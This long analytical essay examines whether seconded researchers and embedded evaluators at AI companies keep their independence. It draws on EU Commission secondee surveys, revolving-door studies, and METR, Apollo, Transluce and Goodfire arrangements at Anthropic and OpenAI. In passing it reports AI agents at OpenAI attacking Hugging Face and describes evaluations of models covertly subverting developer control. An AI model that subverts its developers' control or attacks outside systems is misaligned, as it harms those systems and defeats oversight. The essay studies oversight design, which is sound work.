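The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has borrowed officials from national governments since its earliest days. In 2007 it had 1,132 of these seconded national experts alongside 11,263 permanent policy staff. The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds allowances. Secondments could then last up to four years, and the limit later rose to six. Experts must act solely in the Commission's interest and take no instructions from home, although everyone expects them to go back.

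Critics of the Commission's secondment scheme have mostly feared that the experts would serve their own governments. The concern about a safety researcher seconded to an AI company is that she will side with the company. Any finding that seconded experts side with the Commission, though reassuring to the Commission, should therefore worry anyone who hopes that a secondment will protect the researcher's judgment.

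*The Compound Machinery of Government* (Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, 2008) draws on 50 interviews and three surveys with 169 respondents in total. The surveys covered 72 serving experts, mostly from Sweden and Norway, 46 of the 62 Dutch experts then serving, and 51 Dutch officials who had finished their secondments. The table gives the percentage of each group who felt fairly or very strongly loyal to each body.

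| Loyal to | Serving, Nordic | Serving, Dutch | Returned, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit they work in now | 84 | 98 | 90 |
| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| The EU as a whole | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Their country's administration | 9 | 33 | 72 |
| Their home ministry | – | 73 | 77 |
| Their profession | 77 | 71 | 81 |

Secondees can become loyal to their hosts even when their home employer pays their salary. About 70% of serving experts felt loyal to the Commission, and far fewer felt loyal to the national administration that paid them. One said that in Brussels "you tend to forget the Netherlands". Many said they had become more critical of their home organization's positions.

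However, 73% of the serving Dutch experts still felt loyal to their own ministry, slightly more than felt loyal to the Commission. They seem to have lost interest in their government in general sooner than in their former colleagues.

Many people at home lost interest in the seconded experts, who told Trondal and colleagues that their ministries rarely got in touch. One learned that his boss had been to a meeting in the department where he was working without dropping by. Another sent a newsletter home and found that senior managers paid it little attention. Contact may matter a good deal for loyalty. Only 6% of the Nordic experts dealt at least weekly with ministries at home in their own policy area, compared with 51% of the Dutch, and the Nordic experts were also much less likely to feel loyal to their national administration. But the groups differed in other ways, and loyal people may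 call home more often because they are loyal. Still, a university that lends a researcher to an AI company should probably take the initiative in keeping in touch with her.

In 2011, a larger survey went to all 1,098 experts then serving at the Commission, and about 400 replied. Murdoch and Geys (2012), in *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both?*, used it to study whether experts behave as they do because they calculate what will benefit them or because they adopt the role their surroundings expect. They found that both often operate in the same person, to a degree that depends on education, how long the person was embedded beforehand, and how new they are. An AI company's secondee might likewise soften a report partly with a job in mind and partly because that is how people there write reports, in which case removing the job offer would solve only part of the problem.

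The same survey tested whether having a post at home keeps experts loyal to their governments. It asked them how far they acted as representatives of the Commission and of their own government, and how much weight they gave each side's interests when drafting proposals. Most leaned towards the Commission. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports only weak support for the idea that people who expect to return home stay closer to their governments. How the Commission treated them mattered more. Experts who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff behaved more like permanent staff.

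An AI company that gives a secondee the same badge, perks and team retreats as everyone else may lead her to adopt its norms sooner. The company could visibly treat her as a visitor instead, but colleagues may then tell her less.

All of these results are self-reported. The rules require experts to be loyal to the Commission, so some may have given the answer expected of them. Neither survey covered whether officials agreed with the Commission, which is different from loyalty. An official can be devoted to the Commission and still think its latest proposal is foolish.

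### Loyalties after return

Former Dutch experts were much less attached to the Commission than serving ones (42% against 70%) and much more attached to their national administration (72% against 33%). With groups of about 40 to 50 people, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Trondal and colleagues conclude that the Commission's influence largely fades once people leave.

But the serving and returned experts were different people, and nobody had measured the returned group's loyalties before or during their secondments. No complete list of former experts existed, so Trondal and colleagues found them through other former experts and may have missed those who had moved away from government. Murdoch and Geys surveyed only serving experts. A later project description published by the Research Council of Norway says previous research had "ignored" returnees. It proposes the first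 comprehensive survey of them.

Selection may also be part of the explanation, because many experts had dealt with the Commission before they joined and wanted to spend a few years in Brussels. *Supranationalism in question* (Connolly and Kassim, 2016) describes a long dispute over whether Commission staff acquire their loyalties at work or arrive with them. Selection is a good explanation for why serving experts like the Commission, but a poor one for why returned experts like it less, since they had also chosen to work there.

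If the drop is real, the timing of a secondee's assessment matters. The company could ask her to assess its safety work while she is there, and her home employer could ask for a second assessment six months after she returns. If the second is much harsher and no new evidence explains the change, her surroundings probably shaped one of them. She would need continued access to her notes and confidentiality terms that let her write the second assessment.

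Loyalty to the EU as a whole did last, and was at least as strong among returned experts as among serving ones. By analogy, a researcher back from an AI company might stop defending that company but keep assumptions common to the whole industry, such as that somebody will build these systems anyway. Those assumptions would be harder for her to notice because she would no longer connect them with an employer.

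### Academics on leave and researchers who changed jobs

Few temporary moves in AI safety match the Commission's scheme, where the home employer holds the post open and keeps paying the salary. Academics on leave keep their posts, but the company may pay them and give them shares. Other researchers resign from one organization to join another. Only secondees and academics on leave have a job waiting for them, though people sometimes describe all three arrangements as time spent inside or outside a company.

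David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024 while keeping his Toronto post, according to his CV. A profile by MATS, a research training programme, calls the stay a sabbatical. He led a team of five that designed and built evaluations to meet Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. He also co-wrote a 2024 paper on tests for sabotage by frontier models.

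Three months after leaving, he and several co-authors published a paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. It argues that people could lose control of their future even if AI systems do what their owners want, because governments and companies would no longer need human workers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2025, he estimated a 70 to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. He thought it would be good for everyone to agree to delay much more powerful systems, but doubted that they would. He also said that Anthropic, though it looks better than its rivals, was "doing almost the same thing" and creating many of the same long-run dangers.

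After sixteen months at a frontier company, Duvenaud was not reassured, and he was willing to criticize it. He said tenure let him work on a subject on which most people disagree with him. However, he may have held similar views before he went, and an interview with a professor who came back admiring the company would be less memorable.

Duvenaud's account also suggests that returning to a university may not restore a researcher's independence. He said that the colleagues who think human-level AI may be close have mostly left for companies, and that those who remain in his field tend to dismiss the idea. A safety researcher who returns to such a department would face pressure to worry less from people who have never seen the company's test results. If her views change after she returns, she may have recovered her independence, or she may have adopted the department's opinions.

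Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took a job, rather than a secondment, at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests frontier models. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly and too few technical people worked close to policy. He also found it a relief to do work that he was confident was good overall. Safety research at companies can also speed up AI, and although he thought the benefits often outweighed this, he had found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

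Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he wrote that when he left DeepMind, he had assumed without question that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside AI companies, because of their models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take" and says he had his "AI lab blinders on", a phrase he admits is uncharitable. He explains that some research does go most smoothly inside a company, and that people there easily come to regard that research as what matters. He thinks this tendency, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, confines company safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies.

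This is a rare first-hand description of something close to cognitive capture, and Irving recognized it only after he had left. But his new view fits his new surroundings just as well, since he had spent two years at an institute that does independent research and was about to found a nonprofit that will do more of it. A company could test his claim by lending some of its researchers to an outside institute for six months and asking them, before and after, which research they consider most important.

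Someone who changes jobs can get part of what a secondment offers by staying able to leave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith says he will try to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he quit or if his Anthropic shares lost value. He accepts that some risk of distorted incentives remains. A commenter on the post asks why he would take shares at all in a job where an honest evaluation could cost him huge sums.

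### When the overseer wants a job

Unlike a permanent employee, a secondee whose term is running out may be hoping for a job at the company. Boaz Barak's leave at OpenAI led to a lasting part-time post there. Nothing suggests that the prospect affected his work, but other academics on leave can see that the option exists. The hope of a job can influence a secondee without any deal being made. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an explicit agreement, whereas an official can work out what pleases future employers by watching whom they hire. The usual measures against corruption therefore have no agreement to detect.

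The best evidence that future jobs can bias an overseer comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

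The study compared how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. If an examiner normally grants 60 of every 100 applications, that means about 68 to 71 for her future employer. Examiners could not have produced this result by choosing strong applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21 to 27% less often.

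An innocent explanation is still possible. An examiner might honestly admire one firm's work, approve more of it, and then naturally want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked this in several ways:

- Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to firms in the same postal area as the one that hired them. They did not know which firm would have a vacancy, so it made sense to please all the nearby ones.
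- The bias was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left for firms favoured those near their old university, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

Admiration for one firm's work would not easily produce all of these patterns.

Evidence on government securities lawyers points the other way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies that mislead investors, and many of its lawyers later join the firms that defend such companies. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. It tested whether lawyers who want a private job go easy on defendants to win friends or fight harder to show how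 good they are.

The evidence mostly favoured the second hypothesis, with some signs of the first. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early draft, reported that lawyers who later joined defence firms tended to be more aggressive about referring cases for criminal prosecution or naming chief executives as defendants. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, a critic of the revolving door accepted the findings but doubted that one study could track all its effects. Cox and Thomas still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites* (2019).

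### Why the two studies can both be right

The employers in the two studies want different things from the people they hire. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs lawyers who know how to fight such cases, and an SEC lawyer can show that she does by fighting them well. The firm is not a defendant in those cases, and a tougher SEC may even bring it more clients. A patent firm, by contrast, represents the applicant in the case the examiner is deciding, and its name and address appear next to hers on the patent office's letters. If she refuses the patent, she disappoints the firm's client and probably doesn't impress anyone.

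The studies also made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another, so their result may partly be due to talented lawyers both winning more and getting better offers. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the SEC result is not specific to particular defendants. A lawyer could be tough in general and still go easy on clients of the one firm she hoped to join, and comparing lawyers' overall records might miss that.

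The hope of a better job may make credit-rating analysts work harder on everything but rate a potential employer a little too kindly. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies in which analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies that later employed them, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in one case. One of the studies found that these analysts were more accurate overall. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the evidence also varies between agencies. Earlier research on US bank examiners tended not to find capture.

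A secondee at an AI company is like the patent examiner in the most important respect, because the company she judges might later hire her. But AI companies also want people who are good at finding flaws. If she shows that a new trick gets past a safety filter, the team can fix the filter and will probably think more highly of her. If she says the company should delay its next model by six months, she is far less welcome. The hope of a job might therefore lead her to test more rigorously but soften her conclusions. If this guess is right, anyone checking a secondee's work for bias should look at her recommendations, not just the bugs she found.

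The temptation is also greater than at the patent office, because the gap Moore described between university and company pay is wider than the gap between examiners' and patent attorneys' pay. Barring researchers from joining the host company would not remove the temptation, since examiners were also lenient toward other firms that might hire them. A researcher who expects to apply to several AI companies has reason to avoid a reputation for causing delays at any of them.

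A cooling-off period that covered the whole industry would be more effective, but it could keep good people from taking secondments. Tabakovic and Wollmann raise the same concern about patent examiners, and add that the prospect of a private job may make examiners work harder. They do not think their results alone justify restrictions.

The home employer could instead make returning more attractive. It might guarantee the researcher her own project and count the secondment towards promotion. Some of the Commission's experts kept writing to their ministries partly because they feared being forgotten when promotions came up. A researcher with that fear will pay closer attention to a job offer from the company hosting her.

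### What a short stay costs

A secondee spends much of a short stay learning how the company works. If that takes six months, she can use what she has learned for half of a one-year term, three-quarters of a two-year term and seven-eighths of a four-year term. Four researchers who each stay for one year would give the company 24 months of fully informed work, while one who stays for four years would give it 42. But the four would bring four sets of outside beliefs, and in March's model a steady supply of newcomers helps most when an organization socializes people quickly.

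A short secondment can also end before the research is finished. A test of whether models hide their abilities may take a year to design, run and write up, and a secondee who leaves halfway hands the work to permanent staff, who will decide how to describe the results. She could negotiate the right to finish the paper after she leaves, but she would probably lose access to the model.

Colleagues may also confide less in someone who is about to leave. Many of the Commission's experts felt that permanent staff saw them as national officials with national preferences, regardless of the rules. One Dutch expert's own ministry told its staff to avoid him in Brussels, in case he passed on classified information. Another said his boss at the Commission had used him to leak information to the Dutch. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably wonder what a secondee from a government institute, or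 from a university department with ties to a rival, will pass on after returning.

People sometimes approached the experts because they came from somewhere else. One told Trondal and colleagues that Commission staff would try out a proposal on him to learn whether the Netherlands would accept it, and that he could tell them early when it had no chance. A safety team could likewise ask a secondee before a launch which of its arguments her colleagues at her home institution would not believe. She can answer that well only while she remembers how they think, which is another reason for her to keep talking to them.

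## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator, like a secondee, has an outside employer to return to. But her job is to evaluate the AI company rather than join in its research, and her employer publishes her findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

### The September pledges

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, and many risks depend on how the company supervises the model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo's main example is an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents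 at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose so early in development that tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

Some outsiders had already seen confidential material. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. But METR saw little beyond what Anthropic chose to share.

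In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would have nearly the same access to internal tools, documents and staff as the company's own researchers. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals.

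Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Partnering with an auditor is a much weaker commitment than giving one employee-like access, since a company could partner with an auditor without letting it into the building. OpenAI later presented its own programme as meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he thinks the programme falls short of that pledge.

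### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

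METR's first assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, and only the last two of its eleven weeks came after Anthropic announced the new access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

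The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and figures on computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. They also learned when each model became available to most employees. If Anthropic never released a model, that date may be the only sign that the model was already helping to build its successor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

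METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records of their performance, so errors in those records could have carried over into METR's estimates.

### What METR could publish

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

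METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he gave the same reason for them and said the details were commercially sensitive.

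This is partly a safety argument, because faster rivals would leave everyone less time to make AI safe. But it could justify hiding almost anything interesting about how a frontier company trains its models. Outsiders can't check whether it applies to a particular redaction, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

METR did have a meta-transparency right, meaning it could tell the public what it was not allowed to discuss and how that affected its conclusions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If a company removes six of the ten pieces of evidence behind a conclusion, readers might think the remaining four are everything unless the evaluator can tell them that six are missing. They still wouldn't know whether those six would have persuaded them. It would help if the evaluator could also say whether each missing piece supported or weakened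 the conclusion, but this may sometimes be impossible, since METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

Despite the redactions, METR published information that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. Using figures available only in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

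On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

The arrangement did much more to protect METR's freedom to disagree than to help readers judge who was right. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

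### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One is with Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert the company's control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports.

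METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run. The second will cover OpenAI's monitoring of its models, though METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It will also have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this is not comparable to employee-like access.

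Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. It will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, Goodfire's owners could have more to lose from a bad relationship with OpenAI than most employees do.

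The table compares the four agreements with METR's work at Anthropic. A dash means no information.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 6 with access | 6 | – | – | – |
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | 4 months | – | Two assessments planned | 6 weeks |
| Payment by the company | None, but free use of AI models | – | – | – | None, but free computing, devices and workspace |
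| Company approves staff | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews | Approved employees, and others once OpenAI is involved | Findings go to OpenAI's researchers | – | – |
| Company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
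| Meta-transparency | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Escalation of disputes | – | OpenAI's dispute protocol | OpenAI's dispute protocol | OpenAI's dispute protocol | Contact person, then executives and the board's safety committee |
| Cooling-off period | – | In OpenAI's protocols | In OpenAI's protocols | In OpenAI's protocols | In OpenAI's protocols |

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, though it may examine them. This restriction could matter more than redaction. If OpenAI keeps its most capable models for internal use, as some of its staff have discussed, the public would learn nothing from Transluce about the systems that worry people most.

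However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. This is a sensible way to handle evidence too sensitive to publish, provided the committee is independent of the company. According to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, Kolter and committee member Paul Christiano are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. An evaluator whose findings could delay or stop a launch would depend heavily on those two.

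### Who can talk to employees, and what evaluators can repeat

OpenAI does not let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that his team skipped a safety test before letting colleagues use a new model. The evaluator checks the company's records for the test. If they show that nobody ran it, she can report this, subject to redaction. If they are unclear, she has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer told her. OpenAI might confirm it, correct it or decline to answer. If it declines, she can report that OpenAI refused to attest, but not what the engineer said.

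The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer may be wrong or may be describing a test that another team ran later. Staff would also soon stop talking openly to an evaluator who published everything they said at lunch. But the rule lets the company decide what happens to information that leaves no written record. A request for attestation could also expose the engineer. If only five people knew about the skipped test, his managers could probably guess who had talked.

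OpenAI has also approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. An employee with bad news is unlikely to want OpenAI involved, especially after it dismissed three safety researchers in October in a disputed case about sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

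A less restrictive rule could keep most of the protection against errors. Evaluators might publish an unattested remark if two employees had made it separately, label it as unconfirmed, and give the company a week to respond. The company could still correct mistakes, but could not keep a remark out of the report by declining to answer.

### Narrow scope and missing messages

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to them. She was also troubled that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

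Access to Slack would be useful to evaluators because people often mention a problem to colleagues long before anyone puts it in a report. An evaluator could see whether engineers had worried about a test that the official summary described as a success. But the messages also contain personal matters and trade secrets from all over the company, and staff who knew that outsiders were reading might move their frank discussions elsewhere. OpenAI could let evaluators search only the channels of the teams they assess. This would keep much of the private material from them, but staff might still move their discussions.

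OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The practice is new, and a modest first attempt is better than none, but the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because the promise set its own standard. An employee can use Slack and talk to colleagues without permission.

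OpenAI also had earlier work to draw on. The AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum working conditions of outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document its own conditions, and refers readers to its independence and transparency policy for how it protects its judgment. In September, Apollo had also published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings, and called its principles a minimal starting point. Evaluators wrote these documents, and companies may fairly want a say in the final rules, but OpenAI could have compared its terms with them.

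The narrow scope of each assessment is easier to defend. Six people can't examine everything in four months, and a full answer to one question may be more useful than a brief look at the whole company. But a narrow scope could let the company steer evaluators away from its worst problems. The terms offer some protection, because Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

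### Social ties and revocable access

SE Gyges criticized the arrangement at Anthropic in September, before Anthropic had published any terms. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. For these reasons, Gyges argued, presenting METR as a meaningful check could help Anthropic avoid real oversight.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove their effect on an evaluator's judgment.

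Excluding everyone with such ties might leave few people able to do the work, because the field is closely knit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise matters as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Hugging Face is itself in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. METR could at least apply the accountants' rule to individuals, keeping anyone with a partner, housemate or close friend at Anthropic off the team that assesses the company.

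Money limits staffing less than it used to. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The funding also makes it easier for METR to refuse payment from the companies it assesses. But METR had the equivalent of only two and a half people on its first Anthropic assessment, and qualified evaluators are hard to find regardless of pay.

Gyges' argument about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank examiner works for a government, and a bank can't remove her because it dislikes her report. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement. METR could then tell the public what had happened, which would make Anthropic look as though it had something to hide, but Anthropic could still launch its model.

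Evaluators also have a reason to go easy on the company because they could lose access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the six-week pilot, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while still negotiating for the broader access it wants. Transluce takes no payment, but access can tempt an evaluator much as future jobs tempted the patent examiners. A company could reduce this pressure by agreeing to the terms of the next stay before the evaluators start writing up the current one.

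Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same power to keep out an especially stubborn evaluator. To avoid suspicion, it could give the board committee its reasons for each refusal.

### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Even a completely independent evaluator can be wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

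Cotra gives three reasons. First, companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Second, scientists outside the companies could join the debate on safety standards. Their incentives are different because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. Third, the public could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can choose a friendly or incompetent evaluator without anyone noticing.

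Cotra and Apollo disagree about what evaluators should do with their access. Apollo proposes that companies make explicit safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Its work at OpenAI follows this design, and one of the claims is that training did not encourage subversion. Cotra thinks companies' current claims are mostly too vague for this, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence.

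Apollo's method makes it easier to tell when an evaluator has finished and whether the company passed. It works badly if nobody thought to make a claim about the most important danger. Evaluators with Cotra's brief might find that danger, but they would need to follow the evidence without restriction, which OpenAI's agreements don't allow. METR's first assessment at OpenAI falls between these two approaches, since METR can choose what to investigate but only within a single training run.

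Cotra accepts that limited time and trade secrets make complete openness impossible. The Hugging Face report explained its methods but left out the instructions METR had given its AI tools. She thought a careful reader could still interpret the incident about as well as she could. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard. The subject may partly explain the difference. Outsiders can learn a lot from how an attack happened without learning how to train a better model, but evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research is hard to separate from the methods that produced it.

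A company could show the redacted evidence to a second group of scientists under a confidentiality agreement and let them say publicly whether they agree with the evaluators. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but they would have two independent opinions instead of one. The second group should work elsewhere and, ideally, not know the evaluators' conclusions until it has written its own.

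### Whether evaluators could be socialized too

Embedded evaluators work alongside the people they assess and may grow loyal to them, as many officials seconded to the European Commission grew loyal to their hosts. METR's evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, so they may come to see that team as colleagues.

Longer stays give evaluators more time to adopt the views of the company's staff. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance each quarter of giving up a belief that the staff reject. This is the same invented rate used earlier for a secondee's first six months. The chance that she still holds the belief would be 85% after Transluce's six weeks, 74% after METR's eleven weeks, and 62% after Apollo's four months. Amodei promised ongoing access, so some evaluators at Anthropic could stay much longer.

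Outside evaluators have some protection that a new employee lacks. They arrive as a team and can discuss what they see with people who share their outlook, much as the small groups in the simulations by Fang and colleagues kept their own ideas. Their reports also carry their own organization's name, and colleagues there can question the reports before publication. These protections help less if friends at the company had already shaped the evaluators' views before they arrived.

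METR's published judgments are mildly reassuring about its independence. In May 2026, before the stay, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk from automated research. It thought the survey of 16 employees was weak evidence and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence. During the stay, it saw informal polls in which Anthropic staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, and it treated these as very loose evidence. METR's staff had apparently not become more willing to take employees' impressions at face value. They also did not all agree on the main finding.

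This is a weak test because the models had changed between the two reviews and different people may have done the work. METR had also been dealing with Anthropic since at least 2025, so the May review does not show what METR would have thought without any contact. McCandlish said that many of METR's November conclusions matched his own. They may agree because both were right, or because METR had absorbed the company's way of thinking about the problem. Someone who could see the same evidence might be able to tell, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so redaction can hide an evaluator's loss of independence as well as the company's secrets.

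Several of the terms guard against capture in other ways. Refusing payment and shares reduces the evaluators' stake in the company, and control over the text stops the company from rewriting their conclusions. OpenAI's cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures should make it harder for evaluators to use the assessment to get a job there, depending on how long the periods are and whom they cover. Restricting contact with employees probably limits socialization too, but the knowledge evaluators lose outweighs that benefit.

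A company could instead give evaluators the documents, test results and private conversations with engineers that they need, without including them in its retreats or its talks on why its mission matters. Evaluators could write down their views before they arrive, like the new researchers discussed earlier. A colleague who never works on site could review the same evidence at the end, and if the two disagreed, the report could include both views. If an evaluator can no longer explain why that colleague is worried, another evaluator should probably take over.

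## Rotating auditors and examiners: evidence from four fields

Rotation, or replacing evaluators after a fixed period, could limit how far they adopt the outlook of an AI company's staff. US accountants have rotated since the 1970s, and regulators of banks, nuclear plants and polluting factories use versions of it.

### What rotation gains and loses

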